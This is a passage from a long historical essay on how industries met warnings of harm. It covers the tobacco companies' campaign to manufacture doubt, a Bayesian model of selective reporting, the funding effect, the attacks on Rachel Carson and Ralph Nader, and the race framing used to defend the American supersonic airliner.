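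The mouse experiment frightened smokers more than the hospital studies had. Paul Hahn, president of the American Tobacco Company, answered that no one had proved that lung cancer in any human being was "directly traceable to tobacco", as Time reported. He then brought together the heads of all but one of the major companies at the Plaza Hotel in New York, with the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton. PBS's *A Council of War* dates the meeting to 15 December 1953, while Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* dates it to 14 December.

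A document from that year in Hill and Knowlton's files set out the task, which did not include finding out whether cigarettes caused cancer: "There is only one problem—confidence, and how to establish it".

On 4 January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in 448 newspapers, which reached an estimated 43 million people. They said they believed their products were "not injurious to health" and that distinguished authorities saw no proof against cigarettes. But some of those authorities thought the cancer theory might have merit and wanted more research. The companies also called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration" in their business. They promised to pay for research through a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee, led by a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity". That year a Philip Morris vice president, George Weissman,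 said the company would "stop business tomorrow" if it thought its product harmed people. Robert Kehoe had made almost the same promise about leaded petrol in 1925.

The scientist they chose was Clarence Cook Little, a prominent geneticist. The companies also picked his advisory board, and nobody known to favour the cancer theory sat on the first one. Little explained the committee's choices in a 1960 court case:

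- It had not studied tobacco smoke, because nobody had proved that smoke caused cancer.
- It did no animal experiments, which he thought relevant only to animals.
- It funded no epidemiology, the study of disease in populations.

Those were the main ways anyone could have found the proof the companies said was missing. In a later survey of scientists with grants from the committee's successor, the Council for Tobacco Research, only one in six said their work had anything to do with smoking and health. Most of those surveyed nevertheless believed that smoking caused serious disease.

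According to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, the sugar industry had already set up a similar foundation in 1943, and the foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett, joined the tobacco committee in 1954 as Little's deputy.

### What had stopped being doubtful by 1964

Over the next decade researchers dealt with the main objections. They recorded the smoking habits of healthy people and waited to see who died, instead of asking sick people about their past smoking. By 1964 seven such studies covered more than a million men. Lung cancer was nine to ten times as common among average male smokers as among non-smokers, and at least twenty times as common among heavy smokers. The risk fell in people who quit.

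In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues calculated how common Fisher's hidden trait would have to be to explain smokers' higher cancer risk. If smoking does not cause cancer, and smokers have nine times the risk only because more of them carry the trait, then the trait must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. If 10 per cent of non-smokers carry it, at least 90 per cent of smokers must. If 12 per cent of non-smokers carry it, the explanation is impossible, because more than 100 per cent of smokers would need to have the trait. Nobody had found such a trait, which would also have to be more common in heavy smokers than in light ones and less common in people who later gave up.

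On 11 January 1964 the Surgeon General, Luther Terry, published a report by ten experts who had reviewed the evidence on smoking. He had let the tobacco industry strike names from the list of candidates for the committee. The committee concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men, and that the less extensive data for women pointed the same way. It left other questions open, including how smoke causes cancer and how much smoking contributes to heart disease.

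### What the companies wrote and what they said

The table sets statements inside the industry beside public ones from about the same time.

| Years | In private | In public |
|---|---|---|
| 1953 | Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed 78 papers and wrote that clinical data "tend to confirm" the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer | Hahn of American Tobacco said there was no proof in any person |
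| 1956–57 | Alan Rodgman, another Reynolds chemist, found suspected carcinogens in Camel smoke and wrote that removing nearly all of them "is required" | Weissman of Philip Morris said there was "not one shred of conclusive evidence" |
| 1958–59 | A British American Tobacco scientist toured North America and reported that all but one of the people he met believed smoking causes lung cancer | Lorillard's chairman told shareholders that he believed in "the innocence of our products" |
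| 1962–63 | Rodgman called the evidence against cigarettes "overwhelming" and the evidence for them "scant" | Reynolds told a schoolteacher that medical science had found no direct causal link with any disease |
| 1970–71 | Philip Morris's director of research said that the industry wanted evidence to deny that smoking causes disease | Philip Morris's chairman said on television, "we do not believe that cigarettes are hazardous" |
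| 1978 | A Lorillard scientist wrote that the habit "can never be safe" | A Philip Morris booklet told readers that cigarettes "have never been proven unsafe" |

Four of the six rows compare a scientist at one company with a spokesman at another, and a chemist's memo does not prove that his chief executive read it. Edwin Jacobs, a lawyer for the industry, recalled that in 1953 many of its officials expected the cancer claims to turn out false. Hahn may have been sincere. The rows for 1962–63 and 1970–71 are harder to excuse, because each shows a company contradicting its own senior scientist. Rodgman also wrote in 1962 that Reynolds had left much of its data unpublished because it concerned compounds that cause or promote cancer, or material the company might patent. In 1955, Little had told a television interviewer that any such discovery "would be made public immediately".

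In a 1969 marketing proposal, someone at Brown & Williamson, the maker of Kool, described the policy itself, writing that "Doubt is our product since it is the best means of competing" with the facts the public already had in mind. The writer added that a controversy existed within the business, and that creating one in public would give the company a chance to put across the "real facts". In that context, "Doubt is our product" reads less like a confession than it does alone. But the Surgeon General's report was by then five years old, and the writer treated doubt as something to sell regardless of the evidence.

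In 1972 Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, wrote to its president that the industry had followed a "holding strategy" for nearly twenty years. He described it as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it", according to a passage of Kessler's opinion reproduced on SourceWatch. Panzer thought the strategy had worked in court and in politics but was failing with the public, who needed something else to believe. He suggested two ideas, that smokers are constitutionally different from non-smokers and that many factors cause the diseases blamed on smoking. Cornfield's group had shown in 1959 how improbable the first idea was.

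### How honest research can mislead

Much of what the industry circulated was real research. In 1954 its committee sent a pamphlet of favourable findings to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) uses a computer model to examine how far real results alone can mislead people who reason correctly.

In the model, scientists compare two actions. Everyone knows that action A works half the time, but nobody knows whether action B is slightly better or slightly worse. In fact B is better. For cigarettes, B could stand for giving up smoking. Scientists who lean towards B test it, share their results and adjust their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from new evidence. Policy makers start out sceptical of B, run no trials and learn from some of the scientists. A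 propagandist sees every trial and, without fabricating anything, passes on to the policy makers only those in which B did worse than A.

Suppose B works 55 per cent of the time and 20 scientists each test it on ten patients. A typical set of results looks like this:

| Patients helped, out of ten | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

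Across all the trials, B helped 110 of 200 patients, or 55 per cent. By chance, it helped fewer than half the patients in each of five trials. In those five combined, it helped 18 of 50 patients, or 36 per cent, and the propagandist sends those results to everyone.

Policy makers know that B's true rate is either 55 or 45 per cent. By Bayes' rule, each success multiplies the odds that B is better by 55/45, or 11/9, and each failure divides them by the same amount, so only the surplus of successes over failures matters. A policy maker who starts out 25 per cent sure of B has odds of 1 to 3. If she hears from ten typical scientists, who together report 55 successes and 45 failures, the surplus of 10 raises her odds to 1/3 × (11/9)¹⁰, or about 2.5 to 1, a belief of 71 per cent. The propagandist's five trials add 18 successes and 32 failures, a surplus of −14.

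| The policy maker hears from | Surplus of successes | Belief that B is better |
|---|---|---|
| Ten scientists | +10 | 71% |
| Ten scientists and the propagandist | −4 | 13% |
| All twenty scientists | +20 | 95% |
| All twenty scientists and the propagandist | +6 | 53% |

If every later round goes like this one, the policy maker in the second row becomes almost certain of the wrong answer while the scientists become certain of the right one. Weatherall and colleagues found the same split under many settings in their simulations.

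The example depends partly on counting some trials twice, once when the scientist reports them and once when the propagandist does. Weatherall and colleagues defend this by arguing that repetition does sway people, but they also ran the model without double counting and found that the propagandist had less influence. In this example, if the ten scientists had already reported half of the misleading results, the propagandist would add only about −7. The policy maker's belief would then rise to 38 per cent instead of falling, though more slowly than it would without the propagandist.

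Large trials do the most to protect policy makers from being misled. With 100 patients in each trial, about one trial in seven points the wrong way, compared with fewer than one in a thousand when each has 1,000 patients. Adding more scientists does not necessarily help, because the propagandist then has more misleading results to send to a policy maker who still listens to only ten of them. When the propagandist is winning, a long scientific debate also makes things worse, which is one reason a company may call for more research.

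A company can also run its own trials and publish only the ones that suit it. If it can pay for 1,000 patients, its best strategy is to run 1,000 trials of one patient each and publish the roughly 450 in which B fails, because a single trial of all 1,000 would almost certainly favour B. Weatherall and colleagues conclude that passing on other people's results often works better, because it costs less and is harder to detect.

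They also modelled a journalist who always reports one result from each side. Policy makers still reached the truth, but much more slowly than if they had seen all the results. From 1949 to 1987 American broadcasters had to cover controversial subjects in a balanced way, and the tobacco industry used that rule to get airtime.

None of this measures what the campaign achieved. The model's policy makers never suspect that anyone is filtering their evidence, but real ones sometimes do. In a January 1954 Gallup poll, 41 per cent of Americans named smoking as a cause of lung cancer, and 92 per cent did by 1999. In 1977 an expert told the Federal Trade Commission that almost half of smokers still had not fully accepted that cigarettes were dangerous. Addiction and habit must explain some of that. The model shows that the industry's method could have worked without any false results, so checking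 each study's honesty would not have exposed it.

### Measuring the funding effect

By the 1970s the dispute had spread to second-hand smoke. According to the European Environment Agency, the industry used much the same methods as it had in the 1950s. Landman and Glantz (2009) report that a Philip Morris strategy called "sand in the gears" delayed the EPA's assessment of second-hand smoke by two and a half years, until December 1992.

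Researchers could now test how far writers' ties to the tobacco industry predicted their conclusions. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero collected 106 review articles, published from 1980 to 1995, on the health effects of passive smoking. Two assessors graded the quality of each article without knowing who had written it or what the study was testing. They and one of the researchers also classified each article's conclusion. Barnes and Bero then checked whether each article's authors had taken the industry's money or joined in its activities.

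| Authors | Reviews | Concluded that passive smoking is not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Tied to the tobacco industry | 31 | 29 (94%) |
| No known tie | 75 | 10 (13%) |

They published the result in 1998. After adjusting for quality, topic, year and peer review, they found that the odds of a review concluding that passive smoking was not harmful were 88 times as high if its authors had industry ties. None of the other factors made a clear difference. The estimate is very rough because there were so few articles. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to several hundred, though even 16 would be a very large difference.

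The study cannot show that money changed anyone's mind, because the industry may have hired people who already agreed with it. Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner call this *industrial selection*, in which a company finds scientists whose methods or subjects already suit it and helps them do more work. Weatherall and colleagues give the example of Wilhelm Hueper, whose research the tobacco committee supported. His work was sound and convincingly linked asbestos to lung cancer, which gave cigarette makers another cause to point to.

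Industry-paid research tends to reach conclusions that favour the payer, a pattern called the *funding effect*, but the effect is usually much smaller outside tobacco. A 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, a network that pools medical evidence, covered 75 papers comparing studies of drugs and medical devices. Industry-funded studies reported favourable results 27 per cent more often than the rest, and favourable conclusions 34 per cent more often. Their trials were generally no worse by the usual checks on how researchers run a trial. Part of the gap may arise because companies tend to test drugs they already expect to work. Tobacco in Australia describes a 2017 review of papers in a toxicology journal, in which 76 per cent of those with authors tied to the tobacco industry reached conclusions that favoured the industry, and none reached an unfavourable one.

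### A label that protected the companies

Soon after the Surgeon General's report, the Federal Trade Commission drew up a rule requiring strong warnings on both packs and advertisements. Several states were also considering their own. Congress then passed the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965, which required every pack to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health" from January 1966.

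The same law prohibited requiring any other health statement on the pack, and it stopped the states and the Commission from requiring warnings in advertisements until mid-1969. This early case of federal preemption let the industry exchange many possible warnings for one mild one. The word "may" in that warning was already out of date, since the Surgeon General's committee had found that smoking causes cancer.

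In 1967 Senator Robert Kennedy proposed a label on the front of cigarette packs saying that smoking "is dangerous to health" and may cause death from cancer, with the tar and nicotine content printed beside it. For a meeting with him, the industry prepared a handbook with a short answer to each proposal. Congress strengthened the warning in a 1970 law, which also banned cigarette advertisements on television and radio from 1971. In return, the law barred states from restricting cigarette advertising on health grounds.

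The label helped the companies in court too. When smokers sued, the companies argued that everyone had long known the risks, while their spokesmen went on telling the public that nobody had proved any. In 1992, in a case begun by Rose Cipollone, a dying smoker, the Supreme Court ruled that the 1970 law barred claims that companies should have put stronger warnings in their later advertising. Smokers could still sue for fraud, but for that they needed evidence of what the companies knew.

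The delay from the 1950 studies to the 1965 law was 15 years, less than a third of the delay for leaded petrol. This makes the cigarette case look quicker than it was, because it counts the law's mandatory label as a safeguard even though the law also blocked better ones.

Companies also sold filters and low-tar brands as the answer to health fears, though smokers often drew harder on them or smoked more. Goldberg and Vandenberg compared five groups and found that only tobacco altered its product to make it seem healthier. In Britain the companies promoted voluntary agreements on labels and marketing. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* reports that a 1989 planning document for a large British company shows the companies knew such agreements did not work and used them to head off binding rules.

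### The settlement, the judgment and the 2009 law

The industry's defences failed in the 1990s, after its documents leaked and many states sued to recover what they had spent on treating smokers. In 1998 the largest companies settled with 46 states, agreeing to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to stop using billboards and cartoon characters in their advertising. The settlement also dissolved the Council for Tobacco Research, the Tobacco Institute and a third industry research body, as *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* recounts.

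In September 1999 the federal government also sued, under a racketeering law written to fight organised crime. Judge Gladys Kessler heard the case without a jury. She fined Philip Morris $2.75 million because 11 of its senior managers and executives had broken an order to preserve documents, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*.

Kessler's opinion of August 2006 ran to more than 1,600 pages. She found that the companies had deceived the public for more than 50 years. PBS NewsHour's *Judge finds Big Tobacco guilty of racketeering conspiracy* called this finding "a stinging indictment". In Kessler's account the fraud began in the 1950s, although scientists did not reach a consensus until 1964, because the companies had already recognised the link between smoking and cancer in their own documents. She held that the government had proved fraud in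 "most, but not all" of the areas it alleged, and she did not hold Liggett liable. Liggett had broken with the rest of the industry in 1997 and admitted that smoking causes cancer.

The penalties were light. The government had sought $280 billion in past profits, but an appeals court ruled that the racketeering law allowed only orders to prevent future violations, as JURIST's *Judge rules tobacco industry liable in racketeering lawsuit* (2006) explains. Kessler wrote that this ruling had limited the remedies she could order, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. She ordered the companies to publish corrections and barred them from re-creating their old research bodies. An appeals court upheld most of her judgment in 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to review it in 2010. The corrections did not appear until 2017 and 2018, as the American Lung Association's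 *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry* notes.

The Food and Drug Administration tried to regulate cigarettes in the 1990s, but in 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never given it the power. Congress granted that power in June 2009, 59 years after the first strong studies. The new law let the agency set standards for cigarettes, but not ban them outright or require companies to remove all the nicotine. It also stopped companies from calling cigarettes "light" or "mild" without permission, and gave states back some power over where and when companies could advertise. Philip Morris, the market leader, supported the law, while smaller rivals complained that limits on advertising would protect its lead.

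## Silent Spring and car safety, 1962 to 1972: attacks on the people who gave the warning

The cigarette companies mostly disputed the evidence rather than attacking the scientists' characters. Other industries have preferred an *attack on alarmism*, calling the people who give a warning hysterical, extreme or badly motivated. Later examples include advertisements comparing worry about global warming to Chicken Little, and the word "doomer" for people who warn about AI. Two American authors, one writing about pesticides and the other about cars, faced such attacks in the 1960s, and neither was discredited.

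### The campaign against Rachel Carson

Rachel Carson was a biologist who had worked for the US Fish and Wildlife Service for sixteen years and was famous for her books about the sea. The New Yorker printed extracts from *Silent Spring*, her book on synthetic pesticides, in June 1962, and Houghton Mifflin published the book that September. She argued that spraying DDT and similar chemicals over farms, forests and towns was killing birds and fish and might be harming people. But she also wrote, "It is not my contention that chemical insecticides must never be used."

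Mart (2010), in *Rhetoric and Response*, points out that American magazines published critical articles on DDT as early as 1945, 17 years before *Silent Spring*. In 1957 the Department of Agriculture began spraying huge areas against the gypsy moth and the fire ant, and farmers and conservationists protested when fish and birds died. Carson put scattered findings together in a book that ordinary people would read.

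The pesticide industry began attacking *Silent Spring* before it was published. In July 1962 Chemical Week's *Nature Is for the Birds* grouped opponents of pesticides with people who objected to blood transfusions. Velsicol, which made the insecticide chlordane, wrote to Rachel Carson's publisher, Houghton Mifflin, threatening to sue for libel. NHDWebCentral's *Environment vs Economics* recounts that Velsicol's lawyer hinted at "sinister influences" behind the book and warned that giving up pesticides would cut the American food supply to "east-curtain parity", meaning the level of the Soviet bloc. Houghton Mifflin published the book anyway. Carson had expected trouble, and at her request the firm had already had lawyers check the manuscript line by line.

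The chemical trade association spent $25,000 on advertisements, pamphlets, letters to editors and a newspaper insert, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *Industrial and Agricultural Interests Fight Back*. The encyclopedia entry *'Silent Spring' is Now Noisy Summer* describes how a group of companies including DuPont, Monsanto, Shell and Dow hired public relations experts to question Carson's credibility and occasionally her sanity. In October Monsanto distributed 5,000 copies of "The Desolate Year", a parody of the book's opening fable about a town where no birds sing. In Monsanto's version, Americans without pesticides go hungry while insects overrun the country. Hecht's *How to Make a Villain* notes that much of the denunciation of Carson was itself alarmist.

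Many of the remarks about Carson were about her sex. Ezra Taft Benson, a former Secretary of Agriculture, wrote privately to former President Eisenhower that she was "probably a communist", and wondered why a "spinster was so worried about genetics". A reviewer in Time called her case "hysterically overemphatic". The Environment & Society Portal's *The Personal Attacks on Rachel Carson as a Woman Scientist* collects these and others, including the complaint that Carson, who had a master's degree in zoology, was an amateur because she belonged to no institution.

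In a speech after *Silent Spring* came out, Carson read out a newspaper report about two county farm bureaus in Pennsylvania. Nobody the reporter spoke to in either office had read the book, but all of them "disapproved of it heartily".

### What the critics got right

Some of Carson's critics had read *Silent Spring*. William Darby, a biochemist at Vanderbilt University, reviewed it for a chemists' magazine under the headline *Silence, Miss Carson*, which the magazine later changed. Darby (1962) predicted that the book would appeal to "pseudo-scientists and faddists" and questioned Carson's competence, but he also made three arguments that were not about her.

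Darby's best point was about malaria. Since 1957 a campaign based largely on spraying the insides of houses had cut the number of people living in malarial parts of Mexico from 18 million to 1.5 million. Darby accused Carson of holding that it was neither wise nor responsible to use pesticides against insect-borne diseases. That was unfair, because she had asked whether it was wise or responsible to use methods that were making the problem worse by breeding resistant insects. But she had said little about the lives that pesticides saved. Darby also wrote that she had not produced one example of a person injured by pesticide residues on food, and that she ignored the wide safety margin in the legal limits, usually a hundredfold.

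The President's Science Advisory Committee was meanwhile reviewing pesticides. Its panel of nine included the head of an agricultural research station, a staff member of the Massachusetts Audubon Society, and James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA. President Kennedy released the committee's report, *Use of Pesticides* (1963), on 15 May, less than eight months after *Silent Spring* came out.

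The panel largely agreed with Carson about wildlife. Bird deaths had approached 80 per cent in areas heavily sprayed against Dutch elm disease, fire ants and Japanese beetles, and some of the losses followed programmes that officials carried out exactly as planned. The panel also described how a chemical becomes more concentrated as it moves up the food chain. At Clear Lake in California, the water contained 0.02 parts per million of a close relative of DDT, and the plankton contained 5 parts per million, 250 times as much. The fish that fed on the plankton had hundreds to thousands of parts per million in their fat, and the grebes that ate the fish died.

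On human health the panel was closer to Darby, judging DDT's toxicity to people to be low. Volunteers who swallowed up to 35 milligrams a day showed no apparent ill effects over 18 months, and rats on a small dose had changes in their livers but no tumours. The panel added that nobody could predict the long-term effects from such limited studies. Other pesticides looked worse; mice fed dieldrin, for example, developed liver tumours four times as often as usual.

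Darby was wrong about the safety margin for at least some products. Regulators had set limits for dieldrin, aldrin, heptachlor and chlordane without ever finding a dose that left test animals unharmed, and a hundredfold margin means little if nobody knows what dose starts to cause harm. The panel also objected to a rule that let a company demand registration "under protest" after the Department of Agriculture had refused it. The company could then sell the product without disclosing the refusal on the label.

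The advisers recommended restricting wide-scale use of long-lasting insecticides except where needed against disease, with the aim of eventually eliminating them. They wanted officials to be able to restrict a pesticide on "reasonable doubt" of its safety, which would have moved much of the burden of proof to the makers. They credited Carson by name, writing that people had generally been unaware that pesticides were toxic until her book appeared.

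The objection to Carson's claims about cancer has held up better than most. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed DDT as probably carcinogenic to humans, but it relied mainly on animal studies and called the evidence from people limited. Robert White-Stevens, a chemist at American Cyanamid, made a weaker argument that birds were thriving. He used an annual volunteer bird count to assert that robins had increased by nearly 1,200 per cent in two decades. A raw count also rises when more people take part, and scientists quickly refuted the argument after it appeared in a journal in 1964.

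### The ban, and the deaths blamed on it

The advisers' report did not lead quickly to a ban. American use of DDT peaked in 1959 at nearly 80 million pounds and fell to about 13 million by 1971, partly because insects had become resistant and better products were available. The government began restricting it in 1969. In June 1972 William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, cancelled nearly all the remaining uses from the end of that year, according to the EPA's *DDT Ban Takes Effect* (1972). Manufacturers sued, and a federal appeals court upheld the cancellation in December 1973.

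The delay was therefore ten years counting from *Silent Spring*, or 27 counting from the articles of 1945. By the time of the ban, the makers had already lost most of their American market. Carson's wider plea for restraint had less effect. Mart reports that pesticide use on American farms doubled between 1962 and 1994. American farmers gave up DDT without disaster, but they kept using other pesticides, so Monsanto's prediction of famine was never tested.

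The malaria argument returned in a harsher form. In 1971 Thomas Jukes, who had led attacks on Carson while a chemist at American Cyanamid, argued that a ban would prejudice the whole world against DDT, wreck the campaign against malaria and cost lives. By the 2000s bloggers, novelists and free-market think tanks were saying that the ban had done so. In a 2003 post quoted by OUPblog, a blogger blamed Carson for 100 million deaths since 1972. The blogger also put malaria deaths at 3 million a year, or 93 million over those 31 years, so the deaths blamed on Carson roughly equaled all malaria deaths in the world.

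The American order exempted public health uses and exports, so it didn't stop any country from spraying against mosquitoes. The Environment & Society Portal attributes the World Health Organization's retreat from DDT to mosquitoes that had grown resistant because farmers had used so much of it, which was close to what Carson had warned of. Tina Rosenberg, a journalist, wrote in 2004 that the book was killing African children through its hold on the public mind. It is plausible that DDT's reputation made some aid donors reluctant to pay for indoor spraying where it would still have worked. That would be a fair criticism of the donors, but it doesn't justify a figure in the millions, and Carson had never asked anyone to stop controlling malaria.

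### General Motors and its detectives

Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in November 1965. He accused car makers of putting style and power ahead of safety, and devoted his first chapter to the Chevrolet Corvair, a small rear-engined car made by General Motors. He argued that the rear suspension on the 1960 to 1963 models made drivers lose control. GM already faced more than 100 lawsuits over the car.

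Some executives decided to retaliate. Time's *The Spies Who Were Caught Cold* reports that GM hired a Washington law firm, which paid $6,700 to engage Vincent Gillen, a private detective who had once worked for the FBI. Gillen instructed his agents in writing to look into Nader's "politics, his marital status, his friends, his women, boys, etc., drinking, dope". The agents approached almost 60 of Nader's friends and relatives, pretending to check his background for a job. They asked why a man of 32 with enough money was still single, and they looked for signs of antisemitism because his parents were Lebanese. Nader said that two women had tried to lure him into compromising situations, which Gillen denied.

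Nader had meanwhile agreed to testify on traffic safety to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Abraham Ribicoff, who had also run hearings on pesticides after *Silent Spring*. The detectives followed Nader into the Senate Office Building, where guards threw them out.

Ribicoff called GM to a hearing on 22 March 1966. Its president, James Roche, said that the company had hired the detective without his knowledge, and told the senators, "I want to apologize here and now." Before the session ended, he returned and promised that GM would not investigate its critics again. Ribicoff told Nader that the detectives "haven't found a damn thing wrong with you". Daugherty explains that GM had a respectable reason to offer for the investigation: if Nader was secretly working for people suing over the Corvair, that might have breached legal ethics. But the detectives did not need to ask about Nader's girlfriends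 to find out who his clients were. Nader sued for invasion of privacy, and GM later settled for $425,000.

On 9 September 1966 President Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which let the federal government set binding safety standards for new cars. Nader has said that the spying outraged members of Congress and helped the law pass. It probably did, though Ribicoff's subcommittee was already investigating traffic safety before the spying came to light. Congress was also slower to act than the ten months between Nader's book and the law suggest, because doctors had been asking for safer cars since at least the 1950s.

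### Was the Corvair dangerous?

Nader kept pressing the government about the Corvair, and in 1970 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began to investigate. Its engineers reviewed GM's documents, then tested a 1963 Corvair beside a Ford Falcon, a Valiant, a Volkswagen, a Renault and a later Corvair. They used set steering movements so that differences between drivers would not affect the results.

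The NHTSA's *Evaluation of the 1960-1963 Corvair Handling and Stability* (1972) measures cornering by sideways force, in units of gravity (g). Most cars run wide when a driver corners harder. The Corvair did that up to about 0.4 g, began to turn in more tightly than the driver intended between 0.4 and 0.5 g, and went out of control at 0.6 g. GM's research suggested that ordinary drivers seldom exceed 0.3 g, even when swerving around an obstacle. NHTSA's engineers concluded that the early Corvair was no more likely than similar cars to go out of control or roll over, though they had little accident data. Three independent engineers endorsed the work, but Nader called it a "whitewash".

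*Reconsidering the 1972 NHTSA Report on the Corvair*, on the motoring history site Ate Up With Motor, makes a better objection than Nader's. It starts from a fault that Jerry Titus, a racing driver and journalist, described in 1960. When the car was lightly loaded, its rear wheels leaned outwards at the top. In a fast bend the outer wheel leaned further and tucked under, which pushed the body up until the tyre suddenly lost its grip. Titus found that about 170 pounds of sandbags behind the driver cured the fault, because the extra weight lowered the body and brought the wheels upright.

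An associate of Nader's had asked NHTSA to test the cars at full load and in other conditions, but the agency tested every car only at its maximum recommended load. If Titus was right, that load hid the fault, which would explain why skilled drivers had reported it and the engineers could not find it. This is an inference from the car's specifications and old road tests, since the site did not test a Corvair.

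The study still counts against Nader's choice of example, because he had presented the Corvair as unusually dangerous and the best available comparison did not support that. But a car can be no worse than its rivals and still be unsafe. The Volkswagen tipped so often during the tests that the engineers worried about damaging it. Nader's main claim was about how the whole industry designed cars, and the 1966 law did not depend on the Corvair. Deaths per mile on American roads have since fallen by about three-quarters. Better roads, emergency medicine and drink-driving laws contributed to that, as did the seat belts and other equipment that the law made compulsory.

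### Why the attacks failed

Within months of the publication of *Silent Spring*, a panel that worked for neither Carson nor Monsanto had checked her main claims, accepting some and doubting others, so readers did not have to choose between her word and the company's. Her critics' remarks about spinsters and communists had no bearing on whether grebes were dying at Clear Lake. Nader had no such panel in 1966, because the government did not test the Corvair until five years later, but a Senate subcommittee could make GM's president answer questions in front of the press.

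Independent checking does not always help a warning. The Surgeon General's committee of 1926 was also independent, and it found no good grounds for banning leaded petrol. But lead did its damage slowly and invisibly, whereas people could see the robins that pesticides had killed.

The publicity mattered as much. When Clair Patterson, the geologist who challenged the lead industry in 1965, lost research contracts, few people outside his field could have known. GM's detectives, however, were caught inside Senate offices. Nader later told the Academy of Achievement that GM had used the same detective firm to watch about 25 other critics. If he was right, those people went through much the same thing without a Senate hearing to expose it.

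## The American supersonic airliner, 1963 to 1971: the argument that rivals would build it anyway

In the disputes over pesticides and cars, federal officials ended up judging between an industry and its critics, but the federal government was itself paying for the supersonic transport (SST), an airliner meant to fly faster than sound. It spent nearly a billion dollars on the design between 1963 and 1971. When people warned about noise, and later about damage to the upper atmosphere, the aircraft's supporters answered with *race framing*, the argument that restraint is pointless or dangerous because a rival country or firm will go ahead. Opponents of climate rules have since made the same argument about China and India, and opponents of AI rules make it about China.

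### How the race began

In November 1962 Britain and France announced that they would build a supersonic airliner, Concorde. Najeeb Halaby, head of the Federal Aviation Agency (FAA), had wanted an American one since 1961. He told President Kennedy that if Concorde succeeded, the United States would lose its lead in civil aviation and over 50,000 jobs, and that an American president might "conceivably" one day fly in a foreign aircraft. Yet Halaby had turned down British proposals for a joint aircraft, which helped push Britain towards France, as Horwitch found in *The Role of the Concorde Threat in the U.S. SST Program* (1982), a study based on the FAA's files.

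The Soviet Union was also designing a supersonic airliner, and fear of losing prestige to the Soviets was a major factor, according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note* on the decision. When officials asked American ambassadors for their views, George Kennan, in Yugoslavia, replied that flying to Paris in two hours rather than six was a "matter of supreme unimportance".

On 4 June 1963 Pan American announced that it had ordered six Concordes. The next day Kennedy said that the United States would build a better aircraft. Halaby later recalled him saying, "We'll beat that bastard de Gaulle", meaning the French president.

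Kennedy also gave Congress three possible reasons to stop: technical problems that engineers could not solve, poor economics, and too much disturbance from noise. Primack and von Hippel, in *The Supersonic Transport* (1974), a chapter on scientists' part in the dispute, argue that all three applied by 1969. President Nixon continued the programme anyway, mainly because he wanted the country to "continue to lead the world in air transport".

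### Eight booms a day

An aircraft flying faster than sound makes a shock wave, which people on the ground hear as a bang called a sonic boom. They hear it along the whole supersonic part of the route, in a strip tens of miles wide. Engineers measure a boom by the extra air pressure it causes, in pounds per square foot. Kennedy's proposal called for less than 1.5 pounds at cruising speed, and compared 2.5 pounds to thunder at close range.

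For five months in 1964, the FAA subjected the 300,000 people of Oklahoma City to eight sonic booms a day to test how much they would put up with. The booms' pressure averaged 1.3 pounds per square foot. At the end, 73 per cent of the residents polled felt that they could learn to live with the booms. More than 15,000 people complained, and almost 5,000 filed claims for damage such as broken glass and plaster. The government paid out $218,000.

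The results were worse for the aircraft than the 73 per cent suggests. The FAA had a large centre in Oklahoma City, and many people there depended on aviation for work. If more than a quarter of residents could not get used to the booms, people in other cities were unlikely to be more patient. The test booms were also weaker than the real ones would have been. Boeing's design grew to 750,000 pounds, more than twice the original target, and its expected boom grew to 2 pounds when cruising and 3.5 when accelerating. An unnamed official had told the New York Times in 1966, "We are all-out for economics now and to hell with the boom."

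William Shurcliff, who worked at a physics laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967 and ran it on evenings and weekends. His maps of the "bang zone" appeared in many newspapers. The director of the supersonic airliner programme replied that people would come to accept the boom, as they had accepted the side effects of other advances.

### What the argument has to assume

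Race framing is easy to state in a sentence, but it depends on four separate claims:

1. The rival will go ahead.
2. Coming second, or staying out, will be costly.
3. Restraint at home will not change what the rival does.
4. The harm will be the same whoever builds the product.

If the rival goes ahead but few airlines want its aircraft, a country loses little by staying out. Stopping still does some good if it would slow the rival, or if the rival's aircraft would do less harm.

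The forecast that Europe would build Concorde was sound. The project looked shaky in 1964, when a new British government reviewed it, but France saw it as a matter of national prestige. By December 1966 even Robert McNamara, the defence secretary and a leading sceptic, thought it fair to assume that someone would produce it. The Soviet Tu-144 flew first, in December 1968. Horwitch found that no major American official seriously considered it a threat to American aviation. Yet in March 1971, according to Primack and von Hippel, advertisements for the American aircraft announced that the Tu-144 was about to enter service.

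Officials had good reason to doubt that an American aircraft would lose many sales by coming second. In December 1963 two financiers advising the president, Eugene Black and Stanley de J. Osborne, supported building one but saw no need to hurry. They wrote that a better aircraft arriving two or three years after Concorde would still win most of the world market. In August 1965 government economists under Stephen Enke estimated that, with sonic booms restricting the routes, Concorde would take about a quarter of the roughly 100 sales expected for the American aircraft by 1985. The president of TWA disagreed, saying the airline could wait eighteen months at most, though he added that it "would love to skip the Concorde".

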